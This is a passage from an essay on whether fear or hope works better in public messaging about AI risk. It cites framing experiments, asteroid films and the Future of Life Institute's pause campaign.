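A related dispute is about which emotion makes people act. Those who favour fear argue that people will not restrict a rich and popular industry unless they understand how much they could lose. They can point to the May 2024 experiment, in which the article on AI's risks changed opinions more than the one on its benefits. They can also cite *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998), which the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by skluug, believes helped to win political support for tracking asteroids. But astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter four years before the films came out, and Ord doubts that people worried about other catastrophes could repeat the success.

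Those who favour hope reply that frightened people may stop listening if they see nothing they can do. Being afraid also doesn't help them work out what to ask for, which is why Vicsek and Pinter want to close the imagination gap. A hopeful picture might attract talented people to safety research, since many would rather build something than spend a career preventing a disaster.

The evidence suggests that frightening messages change opinions more than hopeful ones, at least in the short term, but none of the framing experiments measured whether readers went on to write to a politician, join a campaign or change how they used AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think that warnings of extinction have produced little action, but hopeful messages have no better record.

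Campaigners can appeal to both hope and fear, as the Future of Life Institute does. But its hopeful stories would undermine its campaign for a pause if audiences concluded that the good future would arrive by itself. The Institute could test for this by asking people their views on a pause before and after they watch a production of one of its winning scripts.
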